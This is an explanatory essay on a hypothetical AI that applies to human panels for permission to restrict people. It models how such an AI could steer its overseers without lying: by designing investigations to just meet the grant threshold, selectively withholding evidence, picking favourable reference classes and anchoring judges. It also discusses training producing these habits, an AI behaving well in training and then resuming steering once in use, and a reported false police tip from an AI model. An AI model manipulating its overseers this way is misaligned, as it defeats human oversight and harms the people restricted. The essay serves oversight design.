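# When an AI argues for its own preventive measures before human judges: information asymmetry, persuasion and remedies

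## What happens when an AI asks a court for permission to restrict people?

A prevention AI is an AI system that has the goal of preventing serious harm and some power to act on that goal. It might look for signs that someone is planning an attack or engineering a disease, and it might be able to freeze a bank account, shut a building or send police to someone's door. Most of the people these measures affect will have done nothing wrong, so a legislature or the AI's developer could impose a liberty constraint, a rule that forbids the AI to restrict specified freedoms without outside permission. To get permission, the AI submits a prevention application, which is a request to take a particular measure. An adjudicator (a human judge, panel or oversight body) then grants or refuses the request.

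The adjudicator is supposed to check the AI but depends on it for nearly all information about the case. The AI gathered the evidence, worded the request and quantified the danger. It may therefore be able to get the ruling it wants without lying, which would make the check a formality. Judges have long depended on police and intelligence agencies in a similar way. A prevention AI could make the problem worse, because it may argue better than any official and may have read far more than the court ever could.

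As of early December 2026, no court is known to hear applications from an AI for permission to restrict people. The arrangement is hypothetical, and nearly all the relevant evidence is indirect.

### The case for preventive powers

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a widely cited argument for strong preventive powers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal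 things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so seriously harmed themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

The most relevant case here is one in which mass destruction becomes easy. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence does not work on people who accept getting caught, the group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion. Halving it by changing people's minds might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows,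 even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers a catastrophe would take. The state would therefore have to rely on interception, watching people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

Bostrom describes what this could look like in his "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and the system relays suspicious footage to human officers, who decide whether to ask questions, send a drone or make an arrest. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States without such a system might try cruder measures, such as locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of destroying a city. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for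 every real plotter. He is predicting how frightened societies would react and does not recommend these measures, but they show how low a probability can justify coercion when the harm is large enough.

In this sketch the AI only flags, and a human picks the response. A prevention AI would also choose and request the measures, which Bostrom does not propose. But he warns that the time between a dangerous discovery and its use might be hours or days, and human officers could not review footage of billions of people that quickly. A government that already relied on an AI for surveillance would feel some pressure to let it choose and request measures too. As a modest start, Bostrom suggests biotechnology, with better tracking of key materials and closer monitoring of scientists in laboratories.

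### Why the powers would come with limits

Bostrom takes no overall position on whether the world should build any of this, or on whether his hypothesis is true. He also concedes that a surveillance system on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if nobody intends to activate it. He suggests, as one possible safeguard, requiring several independent stakeholders to give permission before the system can operate. A liberty constraint is a simple version of the same idea.

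The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), objects that oppression can enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance and policing move towards totalitarianism, they could radicalise more people, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. Ćirković would rather map in advance which lines of research lead to black balls, and avoid those lines.

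The evidence for this vicious circle is weak. It consists of a novel and scholarly literature on totalitarian regimes, with no estimate of how many people a given measure would radicalise. Ćirković also grants that an unlucky world might need the Panopticon. Still, the objection identifies a harm that a prevention AI could easily leave out of its application. If the AI counts the attacks a measure would stop but not the enemies it would make, it overstates the benefit even by its own standard of preventing harm.

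Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a threat, which has a direct causal chain leading to harm, from a risk, which is only a condition that makes some future harm possible. They argue that treating risks as threats lets emergency measures spread to almost anything, so it matters a great deal who defines the threat. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the research field that studies human extinction, calls the resulting danger "response risk", the chance that a response to catastrophe does net harm. A prevention AI would both define the threat and seek permission to act on it.

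A flat ban on restricting liberty would avoid all this, but it would leave the AI unable to stop the attack in the rare case where it is real. Letting the AI decide for itself would risk restricting people too much, because its goal includes preventing attacks but not protecting liberty. The obvious compromise is to have human adjudicators decide each case, roughly as legal systems do when they require police to ask a judge for a search warrant. This works only if the adjudicators can tell a good application from a bad one.

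### A fictional case: forty laboratories

In a hypothetical case, a prevention AI asks a three-member panel for a 90-day order suspending 40 private biology laboratories. It states a 25% chance that one of them is preparing a dangerous release. In comparable past referrals, 10% of the threats turned out to be real. The panel grants an application when the AI's stated chance of harm, the threat probability, is at least 25%. This cut-off is the panel's grant threshold, and the right level depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a needless closure.

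The application exactly meets the threshold. The panel would refuse it at 24%, and the decision to refuse would be easy at 10%, the figure from past referrals.

The AI alleges that at most one of the 40 laboratories is dangerous, so the order would close at least 39 harmless ones. If the panel granted many orders like this one and the 25% figure were right, it would close 159 harmless laboratories for every dangerous one, or 399 if the true figure were 10%. Both ratios are worse than the hundred innocents per plotter that Bostrom thought a terrified public would accept, though a 90-day suspension is far milder than prison.

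How the panel hears the case matters as well.

- The burden of proof is the duty to convince the adjudicator, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence leaves the question open.
- An ex parte hearing is one at which only the applicant is present.
- An adversarial hearing is one at which opposing sides each present evidence and challenge the other's.

The burden of proof falls on the AI, since it wants to change the status quo. It also has a legitimate reason to ask for an ex parte hearing, one held without the other side present. Notifying all 40 laboratories would warn the guilty one, which could then destroy the evidence or bring the release forward. Governments give the same reason when they seek permission for secret surveillance. But in such a hearing, nobody represents the other 39 laboratories. One remedy is for the panel to appoint a liberty advocate, a person or AI who argues against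 the application on behalf of those it would restrict.

### What the applicant controls

First, the AI controls the evidence, because it decides what to collect and then what to show the panel. Suppose it searches the laboratories' purchase records for equipment that could help someone spread a pathogen, and finds some. It also decides whether to look for the ordinary research projects that would explain those purchases. If it never looks, it holds no exculpatory evidence, so requiring it to disclose everything it holds would not help the panel.

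The way the AI frames the question can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. A one-in-four chance that a laboratory is preparing a dangerous release sounds frightening. Spread evenly over the 40 laboratories, the same estimate gives each a chance of about 0.6%, and a panel that had to rule on them one at a time might well refuse every order. The AI also chooses which measure to request. If it asks for a 90-day suspension of all 40, the panel may never consider a week of inspections.

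When the AI raises the probability that a threat is real from 10%, the rate among past referrals, to 25%, it makes a specific claim about the strength of its evidence. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the new evidence, this means the AI's findings must be three times as likely to turn up when a threat is real as when it is not. The panel could ask the AI directly about that factor of three. To judge the answer, the panel would need to know how often harmless laboratories produce the same signs, and the AI is probably the only participant with that data.

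The 10% figure is therefore valuable as the only number in the case that doesn't have to come from the applicant, if someone else kept the records and decided which past referrals count as comparable.

### Tool or applicant

Courts already see a good deal of AI-made material, but so far human parties have submitted it. An Arizona case from autumn 2026 comes closest to an AI asking to restrict people, because the court had to decide whether the state had grounds to hold someone. On 29 October, a state trooper arrested a driver on suspicion of drunk driving and drafted the report with an AI tool. The report ended with a notice that an AI had helped generate it and that every fact rested solely on the officer's account (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). The court commissioner could not tell whether an AI had written the factual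 allegations, so he could not determine probable cause and released the driver. Prosecutors can still pursue the case later (ABC News, 2026, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*). The police department's lawyer told ABC News that under its policy the trooper remains the author, must check the draft against body-camera footage and is responsible for its accuracy. By late November, the county prosecutor's office had emailed police agencies about AI disclosures in their written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

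A lawyer can question the trooper in that case under oath about whether the trooper smelled the alcohol. When the AI is the applicant, there may be no person with firsthand knowledge of the claims in the document to question.

An AI applicant also has a stake in the ruling, even if it has no feelings, because the ruling affects how well it meets its goal. If a prevention AI's goal counts only expected harm, closing the laboratories serves that goal whether the chance of a release is 25%, 10% or 1%, because the goal ignores what the laboratories lose. The panel wants to grant the request only if the chance is at least 25%. Below 25%, the AI and the panel disagree, and an AI that privately estimates 10% would better meet its goal if the panel believed 25%. A developer could try to train the AI to report its estimate honestly, but the panel cannot tell from the application whether the training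 has worked.

It can be unclear whether an AI is a tool or the applicant. If an official signs an AI's application without being able to check it, the official is the applicant only on paper, and the panel faces the same problem as if the AI had applied directly.

The closest case in recent news to a real prevention application is an incident in which an AI contacted the authorities without a human deciding that it should. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a police site. CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven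 weeks after the tip. The model was not pursuing a prevention goal and did not ask for an order, but the incident shows that a channel built for human informants may accept a submission from an AI without anyone noticing.

Some courts are moving to keep AI out of legal argument. On 30 November 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a US federal judge in Illinois, ruled that no attorney or self-represented litigant may use AI when presenting an argument or during trial, a rule that assumes the parties are human. *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that a lawyer had read out a chatbot's answers to nearly all of the judge's questions.

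The evidence has to come from related fields. Economists have modelled an interested party who chooses what a decision-maker gets to learn. AI researchers have run experiments in which one AI argues to a judge, or two argue against each other, and have measured how far AI-written arguments shift people's opinions. Courts have long experience of hearing only the side that wants to prevent harm, and research on forecasting helps show when to believe a stated probability. None of this evidence fits the case exactly. Judges in the experiments usually face questions with known answers, and their mistakes don't lead to real restrictions on anyone. Officials who mislead a surveillance court risk their careers, but that threat may do little to deter an AI.

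## How can an AI steer a ruling without stating anything false?

A prosecutor who honestly reports every result of an investigation can still get innocent people convicted by choosing which investigation to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out the limits of this kind of influence. Bayesian persuasion means influencing someone who reasons correctly from evidence, only by controlling what evidence that person sees.

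### The prosecutor and the judge

In the main example in "Bayesian Persuasion", 30% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor and judge both know this. The judge wants to rule correctly and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor gains from any conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before the hearing, the prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows these choices, and the prosecutor must by law report everything the investigation finds.

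If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads the judge to convict only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

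No other investigation would win more. If the judge reasons correctly, the judge's final beliefs, averaged over all cases, must equal the starting belief, because evidence that raises the chance of guilt in some cases has to lower it in others. Call the starting chance *p*, the threshold *t* and the share of cases the applicant wins *G*. In each case the applicant wins, the final belief is at least *t*, and in the rest it is at least zero. The average is therefore at least *G* × *t*. Since the average equals *p*, *G* × *t* cannot exceed *p*, so when *p* is below *t*:

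highest possible grant rate = *p* / *t*

The prosecutor's maximum conviction rate is 30/50, or 60%. The prosecutor reaches it only if the evidence leaves the judge exactly at the threshold in every conviction and certain of innocence in every acquittal.

### Forty orders in a hundred

In the case of the 40 laboratories, the starting chance was 10% and the panel's grant threshold was 25%, so the ceiling is 40%. Imagine 100 such cases, of which 10 involve a real threat and 90 are harmless. The AI runs an investigation that flags all 10 real threats and 30 of the harmless cases, then applies for an order in each flagged case. Since 25% of the applications concern a real threat, which meets the threshold, the panel grants them all. The panel has reasoned correctly, but 30 of the 40 orders are unwarranted.

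An investigation like this is easy to design. The AI could flag any purchase of equipment that might help spread a pathogen, then skip the follow-up checks that would clear most of the harmless buyers. The resulting evidence is three times as likely to appear when the threat is real than when it is not, which matches the strength implied by the AI's 25% figure. The panel could not tell from one application whether the AI had stopped looking on purpose, because an AI with no better test available would submit the same evidence.

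The panel does no better by listening to the AI than it would by refusing all 100 cases. Its 25% threshold means it considers a missed threat three times as bad as an unwarranted order. Refusing every case would miss 10 threats, which is as bad as 30 unwarranted orders. Granting the AI's 40 applications catches all 10 threats but produces 30 unwarranted orders. A thorough investigation could have prevented both kinds of mistake.

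The ceiling moves with the starting chance and the threshold:

| Starting chance of a real threat | Grant threshold | Most orders per 100 cases | Unwarranted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 | 15 |
| 10% | 25% | 40 | 30 |
| 20% | 25% | 80 | 60 |
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5 | 2.5 |

An AI that persuaded the panel to start from 20% instead of 10% could double its orders. It could also overstate how bad the harm would be, since a worse harm justifies a lower threshold.

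A judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one would be harder to steer. The economist Matthew Robertson extends the prosecutor example to such a judge. With the payoffs in that model, the judge convicts only if the chance of guilt is above two thirds, which lowers the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve from 60% to below 45%. The prosecutor also has to know precisely how averse the judge is to convicting the innocent. A prevention AI would have less trouble with this if the panel published its threshold or the AI could infer it from past rulings.

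### If the panel cannot see how the AI investigated

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the applicant commits to an investigation plan in advance, that the judge knows the plan, and that the applicant reports the result truthfully. They argue that this is often close to reality. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the constitution if they fail to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. A court could similarly make a prevention AI register its search plan. But the judge in the model already knows the plan and still convicts 30 innocent people, so registration would help only if the court could also demand a better plan.

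Relaxing the assumption can only hurt the AI. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating gives it a higher expected payoff, so it can win at most 40 orders in 100 from a panel that starts from the right base rate and reasons correctly.

The other extreme is cheap talk, the economists' name for messages that the sender can send without sacrifice and the listener cannot check. A bare statement that the threat probability is 25% is cheap talk. If the AI's goal always favours an order, it can always state 25%, so the panel learns nothing from the number and should refuse. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result in a model of conflict, where such messages carry no information because every kind of sender wants the same response. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a sender with a fixed preference can sometimes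 gain credibility by making its self-serving information less precise. The paper's formula implies that this does not work for a yes-or-no ruling when the starting chance is below the threshold.

Cheap talk becomes more useful when the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as their preferences converge. The same logic applies to a panel. Suppose the AI's goal gives liberty some weight, so that it favours an order only if the chance of a threat is at least 20%. If the chance averages 25% or more across the cases above that line, the panel can safely grant whatever the AI requests, and the AI has no reason to misreport. An AI that favours orders from 1% upwards would request them in nearly every case. The chance of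 a threat across its requests might average little more than 10%, in which case the panel should refuse them all.

A panel might be unable to watch the AI investigate but able to count the results, a case between full commitment and cheap talk. Lin and Liu (2022) study this case in *Credible Persuasion*, using the example of a car dealer who promises to pass 60% of cars as sound, including all the good ones. The dealer could secretly pass bad cars in place of good ones, keep the good ones and still pass 60%, so buyers should ignore the dealer's grades. A school that grades its students for employers has no such temptation, because it would rather place its able students. A sender whose preferences don't depend on the truth also gains nothing from a swap, so its announced policy is credible.

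A prevention AI is more like the school, since an order against a real threat serves its goal at least as well as an order against a harmless laboratory. It could therefore win its 40 orders in 100 even if nobody monitored its investigations. The panel would need to know how many cases the AI had examined, including those it dropped, and it cannot learn that from the applications alone.

### Evidence the panel never sees

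In most courts, a judge can check much of what an applicant submits but not what the applicant leaves out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives the classic argument that this need not matter. In the paper's model, a salesman can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, and the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld. A salesman with excellent facts reveals them to avoid being taken for an average one. The best of those still silent then have the same reason to speak, and this continues until only those with the worst facts stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) concludes that a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need a competing advocate to bring out the truth.

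The argument is weaker for a panel that can only say yes or no. Milgrom's buyer purchases more units as the news gets better, so a salesman always gains by proving that the product is better than the buyer thinks. The panel gives the same order at 40% as at 25%. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that a sender may be able to withhold some information when the decision-maker has only a few options. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance in half of the AI's cases and a 10% chance in the other half. In every case the AI truthfully states that the chance is at least 10%. The panel works out an average of 25% and grants all the orders. The AI has no reason to reveal which cases are strong, because it wins those anyway.

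Unravelling also depends on the panel knowing what evidence exists. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts when disclosing them would do the company no harm. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, summarises one model from that work in which the sender may really have no evidence, so a sender with bad news can pretend to have none.

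For example, imagine 100 cases in which suspicious purchases have already raised the chance of a real threat to 40%. The laboratories' project records would settle each case, but the AI has read them in only half the cases, chosen at random. Of those 50, it confirms and reports 20 threats but doesn't mention the 30 cases it clears. The panel sees no project records in the other 80 cases. The AI never checked 50 of these, which include 20 real threats, and it knows the other 30 are harmless. The chance of a real threat among the 80 is 20 in 80, or 25%, so even a panel that suspects exactly what the AI is doing still grants the orders.

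If the AI had read the records in 60 cases, 16 of the 76 cases without records (21%) would be real threats, and the panel would refuse orders in those 76 cases. The AI would therefore get fewer orders if it had a reputation for checking everything.

Hearing from both sides does not automatically solve this. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, models an arbitrator who relies on a plaintiff and a defendant but cannot verify how much either knows. He finds that the unravelling argument "has no force" in this setting. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, likewise find that doubt about the sender's knowledge rules out an equilibrium in which the sender always tells the truth.

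The AI can also choose where the record begins. Jiang describes hedge funds that trade privately before they open to investors. Investors do not know when the trading started, so a manager can leave out a bad first year. A prevention AI that has watched a laboratory for two years could likewise submit only the three most suspicious months.

A panel's limited time makes selection easier. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a certain number of facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. If 2% of the records from harmless laboratories look suspicious by chance, an AI that reads 10,000 of them will find about 200 suspicious ones. It could fill a file with the 20 most suspicious. A panel that knew the AI had read 10,000 records would not be impressed by these 20, but the AI could leave that number out of the file.

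People also seem to be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, so senders did not always disclose. When the researchers told participants after each round what the sender had withheld, behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure. Courts that authorise preventive measures would rarely get such feedback. For example, a panel that suspends a laboratory may never learn about the records the AI left out.

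*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) models a sender's choice not to investigate, which disclosure rules leave open. The sender investigates in private and faces limits on what it can misreport. If the sender can prove at least some favourable news, the receiver learns everything the sender discovered, so the sender can influence the decision only by remaining "selectively ignorant". Escudé also finds that the receiver does best if only conclusive proof is credible, because the sender then has to investigate fully. A panel would struggle to apply that rule to a plot still in preparation, because there may be no conclusive proof until it is too late. The model also assumes that investigating is free and can always settle the question.

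### Framing with true numbers

So far the panel has made no mistakes in its reasoning. Framing, which means choosing how to present given facts, works only on a panel that makes mistakes or lacks the data to correct them.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a chance. Suppose the 10% figure for past referrals comes from 200 referrals, of which 20 were real threats. The suspicious equipment turned up in 12 of the 20 real cases and 36 of the 180 harmless ones. The AI could write that one in four past referrals involving this equipment was real, and that the equipment is three times as common in real cases as in harmless ones. Both statements are true, but a panel that starts from one in four and multiplies the odds by three arrives at 50%. The right answer is 25%, because the reference class for the one-in-four figure includes only referrals with the equipment, and multiplying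 by three counts the equipment again.

The AI can also search past referrals for a group that makes its case look stronger. It might report that three of the last six referrals involving a certain supplier were real threats. If the true rate is 10%, a group of six will contain three or more real threats less than 2% of the time. But an AI that searches 100 separate groups of six has about an 80% chance of finding at least one like that. The panel would need to know how many groups the AI had tried.

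A wrong initial estimate of how many cases are real does the most damage when the AI also controls the investigation. If the panel believes that 20% of cases are real, the AI needs only weak evidence to raise this to the 25% required for an order, so it can flag every real case and three quarters of the harmless ones. If the true rate is 10%, the AI would win orders in about 78 of every 100 cases, and only 10 would be justified. The panel would have expected 80 applications, so counting them would hardly reveal the error.

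Relative risk, which compares one risk with another as a ratio or percentage, can hide how small both are. An AI could truthfully say that suspending the 40 laboratories would cut the chance of a release by 80%, whether that chance fell from 25% to 5% or from 1% to 0.2%. In the first case, the panel would prevent one release for every 200 laboratories it suspended. In the second, it would have to suspend 5,000 laboratories to prevent one release.

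The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that someone is innocent given the evidence. Suppose the AI scans 20,000 laboratories, two of which are preparing an attack. Both show a certain pattern of purchases, and so does one in every 1,000 harmless laboratories. The AI applies to close one laboratory with the pattern, and truthfully states that only one harmless laboratory in 1,000 would show it. A careless reader might conclude that the laboratory is 99.9% likely to be dangerous. In fact, about 20 harmless laboratories show the pattern too:

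chance of a real threat = 2 / (2 + 20) ≈ 9%

That is well below the 25% threshold.

This mistake matters more for an AI that scans everyone than for police who start from a tip. A tip may make the suspect much more likely than average to be guilty before police investigate. A laboratory that turns up in a mass scan starts at the rate for all laboratories, here one in 10,000. The 10% rate from past referrals would be the wrong starting point if most of those referrals began with a person who had reason to be suspicious.

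### Steering without a plan

An AI could do all of this deliberately, by estimating the panel's threshold, working out which checks would weaken its case and avoiding them. The same behaviour could also develop in an AI that has never represented the panel as something to mislead.

Suppose a developer trains the AI by rewarding it whenever a panel grants an application. Training strengthens whatever the AI tended to do before a grant. Reading project records often reveals an innocent explanation, which weakens the application, so the AI gradually reads fewer of them. Applications that cite small reference classes with high rates succeed more often than those that cite large ones with low rates, so the AI cites the small ones more. If the panels reason well and learn from experience, the most rewarding policy is the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, which leaves the panel just persuaded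 enough to grant the application. This is a prediction from how reward-based training works, since there is no prevention AI to study, but it requires no unusual assumptions about the AI.

*Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) draws a related distinction between a liar and a speaker who neither knows nor cares what is true, whom some philosophers consider worse. It models the second speaker as an uninformed sender of cheap talk and finds that uncertainty about whether the sender knows anything can sometimes help the listener. In Dye's setting, similar uncertainty helps the sender hide bad news. An AI trained only to win approvals may be similarly indifferent to the truth, but it could know a great deal about the case, so the *Bayesian Bullshit* result may not apply to it.

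Whether the steering is deliberate affects what a court or developer could do about it. Inspecting the AI's reasoning for signs of a plan might expose deliberate steering, but it would miss habits the AI picked up in training. Rewarding the AI for accurate estimates instead of approvals should weaken those habits. It might do less against an AI that steers on purpose, which could give accurate estimates in training and resume steering once in use.

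Changing the threshold without retraining the AI could test whether it plans its applications around that threshold. If the panel moves from 25% to 50%, an AI that plans this way should adjust at once, while one with fixed habits should keep submitting cases that appear to be around 25%. The test is imperfect because an AI trained with panels that used many different thresholds could have learned to match whichever one applies.

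## How persuasive are AI systems to people who have to decide?

The limit of 40 orders in 100 cases assumes that the panel reasons correctly. A real panel might give too much weight to a fluent argument, so the AI could win more than 40. The best evidence on how well AI systems argue comes from experiments on changing the opinions of members of the public, who did not have to make a ruling. Other experiments show which mistakes judges tend to make, but no AI argued before those judges.

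### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Persuasion was measured against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

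The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
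| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. With coaching, their results were only one point better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

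The AI's advantage seems to come from delivering more information, faster. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

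The researchers can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which would mislead a panel because a weak case can also come with a long list.

The set-up also put the humans at a disadvantage that lawyers don't have. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply. A government lawyer can spend weeks on a written submission, so the AI's lead over human advocates might be smaller in court. But a smaller lead would help little in an ex parte hearing, where the judge hears only one side.

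The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could change what people do as well as what they think. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, though the stake was only £1.

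Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would not protect a panel that rules on the day of the hearing. It might help when the panel decides whether to renew a 90-day order, provided the AI doesn't argue its case again first.

### More facts, fewer of them true

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*), tested what makes an AI persuasive by having 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Conversation mattered more, as two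 models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. A prevention AI might therefore be more likely to persuade a panel that questions it than one that only reads its application.

The researchers had an AI fact-checker rate the models' claims, after confirming that its ratings were close to those of professionals. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but a smaller share in the most persuasive set-ups. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

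The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model that was told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. A court that looked only for deliberate lies could therefore miss many false claims.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. Other models then generated at least 12 possible replies each time and sent the one with the highest score. For the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was small, but it occurred even though nobody had rewarded the models for saying false things. A prevention AI that learned from thousands of panel rulings could also become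 more persuasive and less accurate in this way.

Persuasive AI does not have to be inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. But participants could not tell how accurate their partner was. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

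### Do judges resist better?

Judges weigh arguments for a living, so they might be harder to mislead. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, two law professors and a federal magistrate judge, have tested this on hundreds of American judges, mostly with short hypothetical cases. *Blinking on the Bench* (2007) also reports how 252 Florida trial judges did on three puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers, between the averages for students at Michigan and Harvard, and nearly a third got every question wrong.

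The most relevant weakness for a prevention application is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to whatever number came first. Judges in one experiment read about a teacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident, and decided how much compensation to award. Those told only that he wanted "a significant monetary payment" awarded an average of $808,000, while those told that his lawyer had demanded $10 million awarded an average of $2.21 million. The median rose much less, from $700,000 to $1 million, so the demand seems to have affected some judges far more than others. A low number reduced awards in a similar case, where judges who first had to rule on a meritless argument that the claim was worth less than $75,000 awarded 29% less than other judges.

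A threat probability of 25% could anchor a panel in the same way. Unlike the lawyer's demand, the AI's number may contain real information, and the panel should give it some weight if the AI has been reliable. But the number could still influence the panel after it has found a reason to reject it. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found that judges struggled to disregard information that the law told them to ignore. A lower number proposed by a liberty advocate may not help much. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the same researchers report that counter-anchors are ineffective because people tend to focus on one of the available numbers.

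Judges also make the statistical mistake behind the prosecutor's fallacy. In another experiment, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time. The chance that carelessness caused the accident is:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%

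About 40% of the federal magistrate judges correctly chose the range from 0 to 25%. Another 40% or so chose the range above 75%, apparently because they read the 90% figure as the answer. The judges as a group did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem.

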